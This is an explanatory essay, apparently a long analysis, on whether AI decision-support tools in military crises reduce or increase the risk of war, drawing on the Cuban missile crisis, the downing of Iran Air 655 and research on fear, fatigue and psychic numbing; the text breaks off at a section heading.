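# AI Tools in International Crises: Whether They Reduce or Increase the Risk of War

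## What an international crisis is and where AI tools enter it

An international crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a grave threat, little time to respond and a raised chance of war. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Armed forces now give the people who handle such crises artificial intelligence (AI) decision-support tools, which sort information, assess a situation or suggest actions while a person makes the decision. Some officials and analysts expect these tools to prevent mistakes that frightened and tired people make, while others expect them to introduce new mistakes that could start a war.

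Whether a situation is a crisis depends on what leaders believe. A false report can start a crisis just as a true one can, so software that filters reports can affect whether a crisis happens. Some political scientists leave time pressure out of the definition and require only that governments see a dangerously high probability of war. For a discussion of AI tools, it makes sense to include time pressure, because speed is much of what the tools offer.

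### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the usual division into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation.

Deliberate escalation is a step that a state takes knowing it will widen or intensify the conflict. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to try to strangle the British economy. Inadvertent escalation, in the narrow sense, happens when a state acts intentionally but misjudges the effect on the other side. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed deep into North Korea. American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene,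 but China then entered the war. Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody in authority wanted, such as a malfunction or a navigation error. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

In a looser sense, "inadvertent escalation" means any unintended step towards wider war, whatever its cause. This sense suits AI tools because one wrong assessment could lead a commander to hit the wrong ship, or to hit the intended ship without foreseeing how the other side would interpret the attack.

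Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. Between nuclear powers it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen described how a non-nuclear war could weaken this stability. NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might make Soviet leaders fear that they would soon be unable to retaliate, and tempt them to use nuclear weapons first. Belief in a new technology can by itself also create pressure to attack. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, an essay on military AI, Schneider recounts a wargame that gave players on the brink of nuclear conflict a new cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. The rules warned that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but players dismissed this uncertainty.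 Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

### From a sensor to a military action

Suppose that during a stand-off an infrared satellite detects a hot plume rising from a rival's coast. Before anyone uses force, the government that detected the plume runs the signal through a warning system, assesses it, lists options, makes a decision and usually sends the rival a message. By late 2026, AI was used far more in some of these steps than in others.

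Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that, at the warning step, American radars and satellites use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Much of the newer AI was still in development. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. Software could also compare a launch's exhaust plume with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly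 taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and other work.

Analysts then have to identify the plume and judge what it means, and AI was already widely used for such assessments. The main American tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. NATO had announced in August that its own version was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

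Assessment tools describe a situation or predict what comes next. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that their predictions vary in quality because some rest on physical laws and others on guesses about people. Software can calculate where a missile will land, but no sensor records whether the launch was meant as a test, a warning or an attack. Errors in assessment affect the later steps, as when a false report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

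The next product is a list of options. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, the US military's Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. (A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and that answers questions and writes documents.) Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that this helped the command generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces struck 13,000 targets over 38 days. Later tools aim to be faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Another project, Thunderforge, brought planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More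 Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is a vendor's advertisement, so its figure deserves little weight, and faster planning does not necessarily produce better plans.

Most of this experience comes from a campaign already under way, when commanders were choosing targets. Leaders in a crisis are deciding whether to fight at all, and a tool that ranks targets well may be of little use for that decision.

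The decision to use nuclear weapons stayed with people, at least on paper. SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly said they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. China and the United States publicly agreed on the principle in November 2024. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective body to authorize one. But whoever decides may be working from material that software has selected, ordered and phrased. SIPRI's main concern about decision-support tools is that they could weaken human judgment along the way, more than that machines could replace leaders outright.

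Leaders also have to communicate with the rival, by hotline, through diplomats or in public. Pentagon officials have promoted Maven for combining data and for targeting, not for diplomacy. AI can still affect communication indirectly, because rivals also interpret military moves as messages. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defense site for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles in the conflict as a major escalation. Software that ranks options only by military effect would not account for how a rival might interpret them either.

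Automation has been used longest in the last step, military action. Pilots of the F/A-18, a US Navy jet, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025) gives this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* and also describes weapons that loiter over an area, search for targets by themselves and strike. In both cases, a person starts the process and the machine then acts without further human approval.

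Bad advice from an AI tool does harm only if a person accepts it, while a bad automatic action does harm unless a person steps in. In practice this difference can be small, because an officer with ninety seconds to check a recommendation may do little more than approve it. Kahn warns that having a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

### The argument that the tools lower the risk

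The case for AI tools in a crisis has four premises:

1. Fear and fatigue cause many of the dangerous errors that people make in crises.
2. AI tools are free of fear and fatigue, or relieve people of them.
3. The errors that the tools add are fewer or less dangerous than the errors they remove.
4. People weigh the tools' advice well.

If all four hold, the risk of war falls. Peters (2026) takes this side in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, arguing that AI could help people understand the ways a conflict can escalate, though he would never let a computer decide on nuclear use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, claimed more generally at a conference Harper covered that AI can help military leaders make better decisions faster.

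Historical records and laboratory experiments can provide evidence on the premise about fear and fatigue. The premise is stronger if exhausted or frightened officials misjudged matters that rested colleagues got right. It is weaker if the worst errors came from calm people with wrong beliefs, or if fear made leaders careful, since a tool that removed the fear would then also remove a reason for caution.

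Whether the tools escape these pressures depends partly on the software and partly on how it changes its users' workload. A language model does not tire, but it has learned from the writing of people who did, so it would be useful to test whether its advice changes as a simulated crisis grows more threatening. Kahn expects AI to reduce the mental load on people under stress, and comparing errors late in a long shift, with and without the tool, could test this. But a tool that speeds up the whole operation could also leave its users with more to do.

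To compare the errors that AI tools add with those they remove, researchers would need to watch whole teams work, some with the tools and some without, in conditions close to a real crisis. They would also have to weigh each error by its consequences, because a simple count would be misleading.

The premise about advice requires calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a source in proportion to how often it is right in the situation they face. Experiments can measure how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong, would count against the premise, as would a tendency to ignore the machine when it is right.

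### The argument that the tools raise the risk

The case against has a different starting point, the behavior of the tools when something goes wrong:

1. The tools fail in ways that tests do not reveal.
2. Crises are the unusual conditions that expose such failures.
3. People may not catch the failures in time.
4. One failure can be catastrophic.

If these premises hold, the risk of war can rise even while average accuracy improves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that officers without a tool get 10 judgments in 100 wrong, and that each wrong judgment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a war. The expected number of wars per 100 judgments is then 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. With a tool, the officers make only four errors. Three are as dangerous as before, but the fourth is a confident false warning that reaches every headquarters at once and has a 1-in-50 chance of starting a war.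 The expected number is now 3 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.023. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 96 percent, but the risk has more than doubled. If the fourth error were sufficiently less dangerous, the tool would reduce the risk instead, so accuracy scores alone cannot settle the dispute.

SIPRI also takes this side, warning that opaque recommendations and shorter decision times could contribute to nuclear escalation even where AI stays outside nuclear weapon systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safeguards exist. Schneider partly agrees with both sides, and thinks that AI may lessen the danger of fear, anger and fatigue during a war but that overconfidence in AI could lead states into war.

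The premise about hidden failures would gain support if systems passed their tests and then failed in service in ways no tester had listed. A long record of field failures at the rates measured in testing would weaken it. Such a record requires thorough testing, and Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon does enough. A January 2026 strategy required the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In May, it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry write that its capacity to evaluate them did not grow to match.

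CSET gives a reason to expect crises to expose such failures. AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and data about war are scarce. An adversary will also try to deceive the tools. Exercises built around surprise and deception could test this expectation directly. If a tool did as well in them as in routine work, that would be evidence against it.

Whether people catch a failure depends on how long they need to find it and how long the crisis allows. SIPRI notes that even users who fully understand a system's logic may lack the time to check its output. Cases in which an officer recognized a false alarm and stopped it are evidence that people can catch failures in time, provided the officer had independent information.

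How much damage one failure can do depends a good deal on how states keep their weapons. Russia and the United States can launch some nuclear forces within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover an error. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare. In 1962, for example, American leaders held off on retaliating even after Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes over Cuba. If errors seldom start wars, tools that add or remove errors change the risk of war less than their critics fear or their supporters hope. The record is less reassuring about nuclear war. Even if the chance of one had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the world would have had about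 a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

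## How fear and fatigue lead to wrong decisions

The case for AI tools starts from the premise that fear and fatigue cause many of the dangerous errors people make in crises. Fear, stress, fatigue and time pressure can each lead an official to misjudge a crisis, and a tool may help with one of them but not another.

Fear is a response to danger. It fixes attention on the threat, so the victim of an armed robbery often remembers the gun better than the robber's face. A frightened observer is also quicker to take an unclear shape for an enemy. Stress is broader. *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress* defines it as arising when demands tax or exceed a person's resources. An officer following three radio circuits and a radar screen can be severely stressed without being afraid. Some stress helps, because it readies body and mind to respond, but an overloaded person drops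 tasks, skips checks and settles for the first acceptable option.

Fatigue builds up over hours and days. Tired people miss signals on a screen, forget what they have just heard and tend to stick to a plan after the facts have changed. Time pressure comes from the situation, so even a calm, rested person will consider fewer options in a minute than in an hour.

Software can monitor a radar screen all night, which addresses one effect of fatigue, and it can summarize incoming reports, which may ease overload. It can give people more time to decide before a missile arrives only by detecting the missile sooner or by doing some of the work faster.

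### Experiments on stress and lost sleep

Fear and exhaustion usually occur together in military training, so their effects are hard to separate. The psychiatrist Charles Morgan and colleagues came close to separating them in a 2004 study of 509 American service members at a survival school. Instructors confined the trainees in a mock prison camp and put each of them through two interrogations of about 40 minutes, one with physical confrontation and one without. A day after their release, when they had eaten and slept, the trainees tried to identify their interrogators. In live line-ups, 62 percent recognized the interrogator from the milder session, but only 30 percent recognized the one from the physical session. Hunger and lost sleep cannot easily explain the gap, because each trainee went through both sessions.

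People under threat also consider fewer alternatives before they decide. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave about 100 students multiple-choice problems on a computer and told some of them to expect electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at every option, and they went through the options less systematically.

Navy SEAL candidates get very little sleep during the "Hell Week" of their training. After 72 hours, their vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals, had fallen by 37 percent, and their working memory had also declined, according to *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress*. The same article describes a 53-hour exercise after which elite Army soldiers did about 20 percent worse on a reaction-time test and about 40 percent worse on a timed memory task.

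People at the end of such an exercise are hungry and physically worn out as well as short of sleep. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers*, a review of studies on underfed troops, covers several in which vigilance, memory and reasoning got worse, but also some in which thinking stayed the same or improved. Recruits in US Army basic training got better at parts of logical reasoning, memory and vigilance. Extra carbohydrate was enough to keep vigilance up during one day of simulated operations. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* reports that 200 to 300 milligrams of caffeine improved the SEAL candidates' vigilance and reaction time, so sleepiness seems to account for part of the decline. An AI tool meant to make up for operators' tiredness should at least work better than caffeine.

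These tests resemble a radar operator's work much more than a president's. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* cautions that even among soldiers, a skill essential in one job may hardly matter in another. None of the experiments tested how exhausted people judge a rival government's intentions.

### Leaders in 1914 and 1962

The evidence about leaders is historical. The American political scientist Ole Holsti studied messages that leaders and diplomats of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia wrote in the weeks before the First World War. He and his colleagues coded statements in them by subject, such as hostility, time and freedom of choice, and tracked how the statements changed from late June to early August 1914.

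As the crisis grew worse, the writers mentioned time pressure more often and looked less far ahead. They also increasingly described their own side as having no choice, while believing their enemies were still free to stop. This combination is dangerous because a government that thinks only its enemy can turn back will wait for the enemy to do so.

The pattern is consistent with stress narrowing the search for alternatives, but it has other possible explanations. Some options really had disappeared. Russian generals warned that a partial mobilization would wreck their plans for a full one, and the German war plan required a rapid attack through Belgium. A government that wants to blame its rival for a war also has a reason to write that it has no choice, whatever its leaders believe.

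The Cuban missile crisis provides better evidence of exhaustion, though not of its effect on the outcome. President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote afterwards that fatigue had numbed the good sense of normally articulate men. The political scientist Alexander George later reported that two important advisers became passive under the strain and that colleagues took over their duties.

Yet the group's judgment seems to have improved as its members grew more tired. On the first day, October 16, the group mostly discussed air strikes on the missile sites. After several days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leaders time to back down. He later said that the group would probably have chosen less prudently if it had had to act within the first 24 hours. The benefit of extra time to consider alternatives apparently outweighed the harm from lost sleep.

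### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers tracked aircraft and guided missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's data tapes gave his team a rare exact record of what people could have known under stress, and let them compare what Aegis had recorded, second by second, with what the crew remembered and reported.

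The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat center. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable that the ship's crew had.

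About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. An operator first labeled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then noticed a transponder code (an automatic radio reply to a radar signal) that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. Another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers III. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, which the airliner's pilot probably did not hear. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer who relayed tactical information began reporting that it was losing altitude. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds later.

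| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Steady climb, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only code 6760, in the mode that civilian aircraft use | Code 1100, in a military mode |
| Position | Inside the airway, about 3 miles from its center | Moving into an attack position |
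| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

Aegis's operators labeled the plane, first as an assumed enemy and then as an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the inquiry that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* wrongly says that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the claim and treats the case as algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from a machine, but Aegis gave no such advice.

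Aegis had accurate measurements, and someone reading them carefully could have inferred from the steady climb and civilian code that the aircraft was an airliner. That inference would still have been uncertain, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian routes. The altitude was also easy to overlook because it appeared as a number on small readouts at individual consoles, and the large screens could not show it in real time.

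### "Scenario fulfillment" and Arkin's argument

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain course of events unconsciously distort new evidence until it fits. The petty officer had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, and it was not responding to warnings. An attacking aircraft would next dive towards the ship, and he apparently perceived a dive although the altitude on his console was rising. By the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

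The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses this case to argue for autonomous weapons. Arkin says people under stress accept new information only when it fits what they already believe. A machine does not fear for its own survival, and engineers can design it to give full weight to contrary evidence. A very simple program on the Vincennes could have detected that the aircraft was climbing. The Aegis data put it at 9,200 feet when it was 22 miles away, 11,230 feet at 16 miles and 12,370 feet at 12 miles.

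Arkin is right about the altitude, but identifying the aircraft was harder.

A program without fear would still have received the false transponder code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it starts with even odds of a fighter or an airliner. The military code multiplies the odds of a fighter by 20, and the climb then multiplies the odds of an airliner by three. The final odds are 20 to 3 in favor of a fighter, a probability of about 87 percent. The program would have misidentified the airliner even though it combined the evidence correctly.

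Fear probably had little to do with the false code. Fogarty's team concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen but left a separate range setting near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions could then have allowed the ship to receive a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

Even the imagined dive has other possible explanations. Fogarty acknowledged that the petty officer might have called out the shrinking distance, which listeners mistook for altitude, or confused the two numbers. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more blame on the design of Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had pressed for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to work this out themselves during combat by comparing readings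 from different moments. Ding also cites later studies that attribute the crew's mistakes to too much information and awkward displays rather than a shared bias.

Another theory is that the crew read data on the wrong plane because of a change in track numbers, the labels Aegis used to tell aircraft apart. The system changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number passed to an American naval aircraft that was coming in to land. Anyone who then asked for data on 4474 would have received the naval aircraft's. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that does not exclude confusion over the old number. The team's timeline shows an operator briefly calling up 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew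 reported for the airliner, which fits the theory but may be a coincidence.

The senior officers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He thought the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it was unidentified, was approaching from a partly military airfield and was not answering. If Crowe was right, a calm crew with perfect readings might also have shot it down.

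A comparison with the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not involved in the gunfight, suggests the opposite. Its crew saw the same aircraft climbing, and two of them thought it was a pilgrim flight. The captain judged that it was not a threat and turned to something else. But that judgment was easier to make because the airliner was not heading for the Sides.

### Errors that calm people also make

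People can pass on a false report from a trusted channel even when they are not frightened. Crowe had himself repeated the crew's mistakes in Washington, far from the fighting. The first official account wrongly described the plane as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

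Organizational routine can be just as dangerous. American U-2 spy planes continued their routine flights to collect air samples during the Cuban crisis, and on October 27, 1962, at the height of the crisis, one strayed into Soviet airspace after its pilot lost his bearings. Well-rested people are also prone to wishful thinking. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 believing that Britain would not fight for them, the same kind of mistake that American leaders had made about China in 1950.

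People also make wrong decisions when they are in no danger. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers, sitting safely at a computer, to watch video clips and decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only at someone with clear hostile intent. In one set of clips, they chose wrongly much more often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. If the statistical model is the usual logistic one, the estimates for the sharper clips imply that the trainees were wrong about 71 percent of the time when the person held a camera and 7 percent when the person held a rifle.

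Experienced people show a similar weakness in thinking about nuclear crises. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop in which analysts, former military advisers and others worked through a simulated crisis. Almost from the start, before the game had introduced any uncertainty, participants assumed that leaders could raise and lower tension precisely. Pogrebna and Paul think that fear and time pressure amplify such biases, which means that removing the pressure would leave the biases in place. Their evidence comes from participants' discussions, so it cannot show how much pressure strengthens the biases.

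Bluffing leads to mistakes even when everyone reasons well. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that governments have reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight, since a convincing threat may win a concession without a war. Their rivals know this and discount the threats. A government that stands firm because it correctly estimates a 70 percent chance that its rival is bluffing will still be wrong in three of ten such cases. Better-rested leaders would make this mistake just as often, though better intelligence might reduce it.

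### How large a share belongs to fear and fatigue

Accident data offer the closest estimate of the share of wrong decisions due to fatigue. Researchers have linked between 12 and 25 percent of the most severe military accidents to fatigue, according to *Sleep and Military Members*. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* gives a much higher figure, 80 to 85 percent, but it covers every kind of lapse in thinking, including those of people who are neither tired nor afraid. There is no comparable figure for fear.

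Neither estimate can be applied to crises. An accident "linked" to fatigue might also have happened to a rested person, and a driver who falls asleep makes a different kind of error from a minister who misreads a threat. No one has compiled a representative list of crisis errors with their causes. The case records also tend to focus on the people on the spot. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, and argues that the officers who staff such inquiries tend to avoid questions about how the military bought and designed its equipment.

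The premise that fear and fatigue lead to wrong decisions is therefore much better supported for crews and watch officers than for heads of government. For crews, experiments show large drops in performance after days without proper sleep, and the Vincennes case shows how an error at a console can reach the person who decides. For leaders, the evidence is consistent with an effect of stress, but it does not show how large the effect is or how often fear prevented a mistake. Even if the highest estimate of fatigue's share in accidents applied to crises, a tool that eliminated all errors caused by fatigue would leave three-quarters of errors in place.

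## Fear as a reason for restraint

The case for AI tools assumes that less fear means less danger, though its supporters rarely say so. The assumption is plausible in a case like the Vincennes, where a sailor who feared an aircraft a few miles away reported that it was diving when it was not. But a head of government may fear the war that the next decision could start, and this fear is a motive to hold back and look for a way out. One person can have both fears at once, and a tool that calms the person may weaken both.

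### The threat that leaves something to chance

Fear of war is central to the standard theory of how nuclear powers put pressure on each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) starts from the problem that a threat to launch a deliberate nuclear attack on a state with a second-strike capability is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can take steps that might lead to a war nobody chooses, such as putting forces on high alert or sending warships close to the rival's. These steps make accidents and misread signals more likely for both sides, and the danger grows until one government finds it intolerable and gives way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

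Schelling compared brinkmanship to two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may then give in. The threat fails if the other climber does not fear falling, and if neither fears it, nothing stops them from going over the edge.

The more leaders fear nuclear war, the less risk of it they will accept before backing down. Let C be the loss a leader expects from backing down, W the loss from nuclear war, and p the chance that standing firm leads to war. Backing down is the better choice when p × W is greater than C, or p is greater than C/W. A leader who thinks war is 100 times worse than backing down will back down once the chance of war passes 1 percent, while one who thinks it is only 10 times worse will hold out until 10 percent. If leaders on both sides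 think it is only 10 times worse, the risk can climb to 10 percent before either has a reason to back down.

The formula assumes that giving way makes the leader safer. A leader who believes an attack is coming regardless may think giving way won't help, and may prefer to strike first.

### The letters of October 1962

The letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis are good evidence that fear can produce concessions. On October 26 Khrushchev wrote that the two governments were pulling on a rope with a "knot of war" in it, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter it would get. He recalled living through two wars, and he offered to remove the Soviet weapons from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

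Kennedy replied by accepting the terms of October 26, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles in Cuba. In his letter he complained about the American spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace the day before, which Soviet forces could easily have taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy answered that "events could have become unmanageable".

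Kennedy and Khrushchev were both describing the danger in Schelling's theory, a war that neither would have chosen. They also settled within about a day of the worst accidents of the crisis. The letters are bargaining documents, though, and Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate the danger to frighten Kennedy. A calm Soviet leader might have withdrawn too, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons and much stronger forces around Cuba. Military weakness cannot explain why Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he considered them obsolete, so he was giving up little.

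Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, reacted differently to the same danger. Overnight on October 26–27, he wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack was almost certain within three days. He urged the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Castro did not think a concession could prevent the attack, so the danger gave him no reason to make one. Fear of war seems to restrain leaders only while they believe they can still avoid it.

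### Fear and anger

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that fear and anger affect risk-taking in opposite ways, though people who want to take "emotion" out of crisis decisions usually mean both. In one study they gave students a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Students with a fearful temperament leaned towards the certain program, while those with an angry temperament leaned towards the gamble.

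Some other trait that goes along with temperament might explain the difference, so Lerner and Keltner also induced fear and anger directly. They asked people to write about what made them most afraid or most angry, and then to estimate their chances of good and bad life events. The frightened writers were more pessimistic than the angry ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and other colleagues ran a similar exercise with nearly 1,000 Americans. Fear again raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them.

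Removing anger from a crisis should therefore make leaders more careful and removing fear should make them less careful, so the effect of removing both depends on which was stronger. By several accounts, Kennedy's first reaction to the missiles in Cuba was fury at Khrushchev's deception. A tool that calmed everyone on October 16, when they were discussing air strikes, might have helped, but on October 27 it might have removed a reason to settle. The experiments involve small decisions on paper, however, and the cautious choice in the disease problem may have no equivalent in a crisis. A frightened leader may expect an attack, which can make a first strike look like the cautious option.

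Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to how certain people feel about what is happening and how much in control of it they feel. Angry people tend to feel both certain and in control, while frightened people feel neither. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people. An AI tool that makes its users feel certain and in control might therefore make them more willing to take risks without making them angry. This is an extrapolation, because Lerner and Keltner manipulated emotions rather than advice.

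### Psychic numbing

Fear of war restrains leaders only if they can feel how bad the war would be. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. In the formula, numbing lowers W, the loss the leader expects from war, and so raises the level of risk the leader will accept.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. Respondents could let the war continue or end it quickly with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half that it would kill 2 million. The surveys also varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the war continued.

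Across all these versions, 31.6 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 people, and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million. A twentyfold increase in deaths therefore reduced support by only four percentage points. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers, which for the larger strike means 20,000 civilians killed per soldier saved. The numbing was not complete. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50 percent supported the smaller strike and 36 percent the larger.

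Concern for American soldiers made respondents more willing to choose a nuclear strike. When the scenario mentioned no American deaths, only about one in seven chose one. Whether fear leads to restraint therefore depends on what people fear as well as how strongly they fear it.

Slovic and colleagues then showed all respondents both strikes side by side. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for it fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one of the two strikes rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Many now found the smaller strike acceptable by comparison, and one wrote, "It seems like 100,000 is way better than 2 million."

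Slovic and Lin (2026) apply these findings to AI in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that AI can contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm. It can deliver warnings, images and reports faster than people can absorb them, and some will be false or lack context. Even accurate information does not by itself make leaders appreciate the suffering that casualty figures represent, since the respondents in the survey had accurate figures and still gave them little weight.

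Their article overstates the rise to 40 percent by presenting it as a general result. Among respondents who had first seen the smaller strike, total support for nuclear use barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. The survey also involved neither AI nor time pressure, so the claim that AI makes numbing worse rests on argument rather than survey data. The best-supported point is that a planning tool that ranks several strikes by expected deaths sets up the kind of comparison that made a nuclear attack more acceptable to many respondents. A staff officer with a printed list can do the same, but the tool can produce more options, faster.

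The survey did not measure numbing in leaders, so it is uncertain whether presidents are as numb as the respondents. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs gives a reason to expect numbing in leaders too, arguing that expertise does not protect them because they have the same brains as everyone else.

### Handing the threat to a machine

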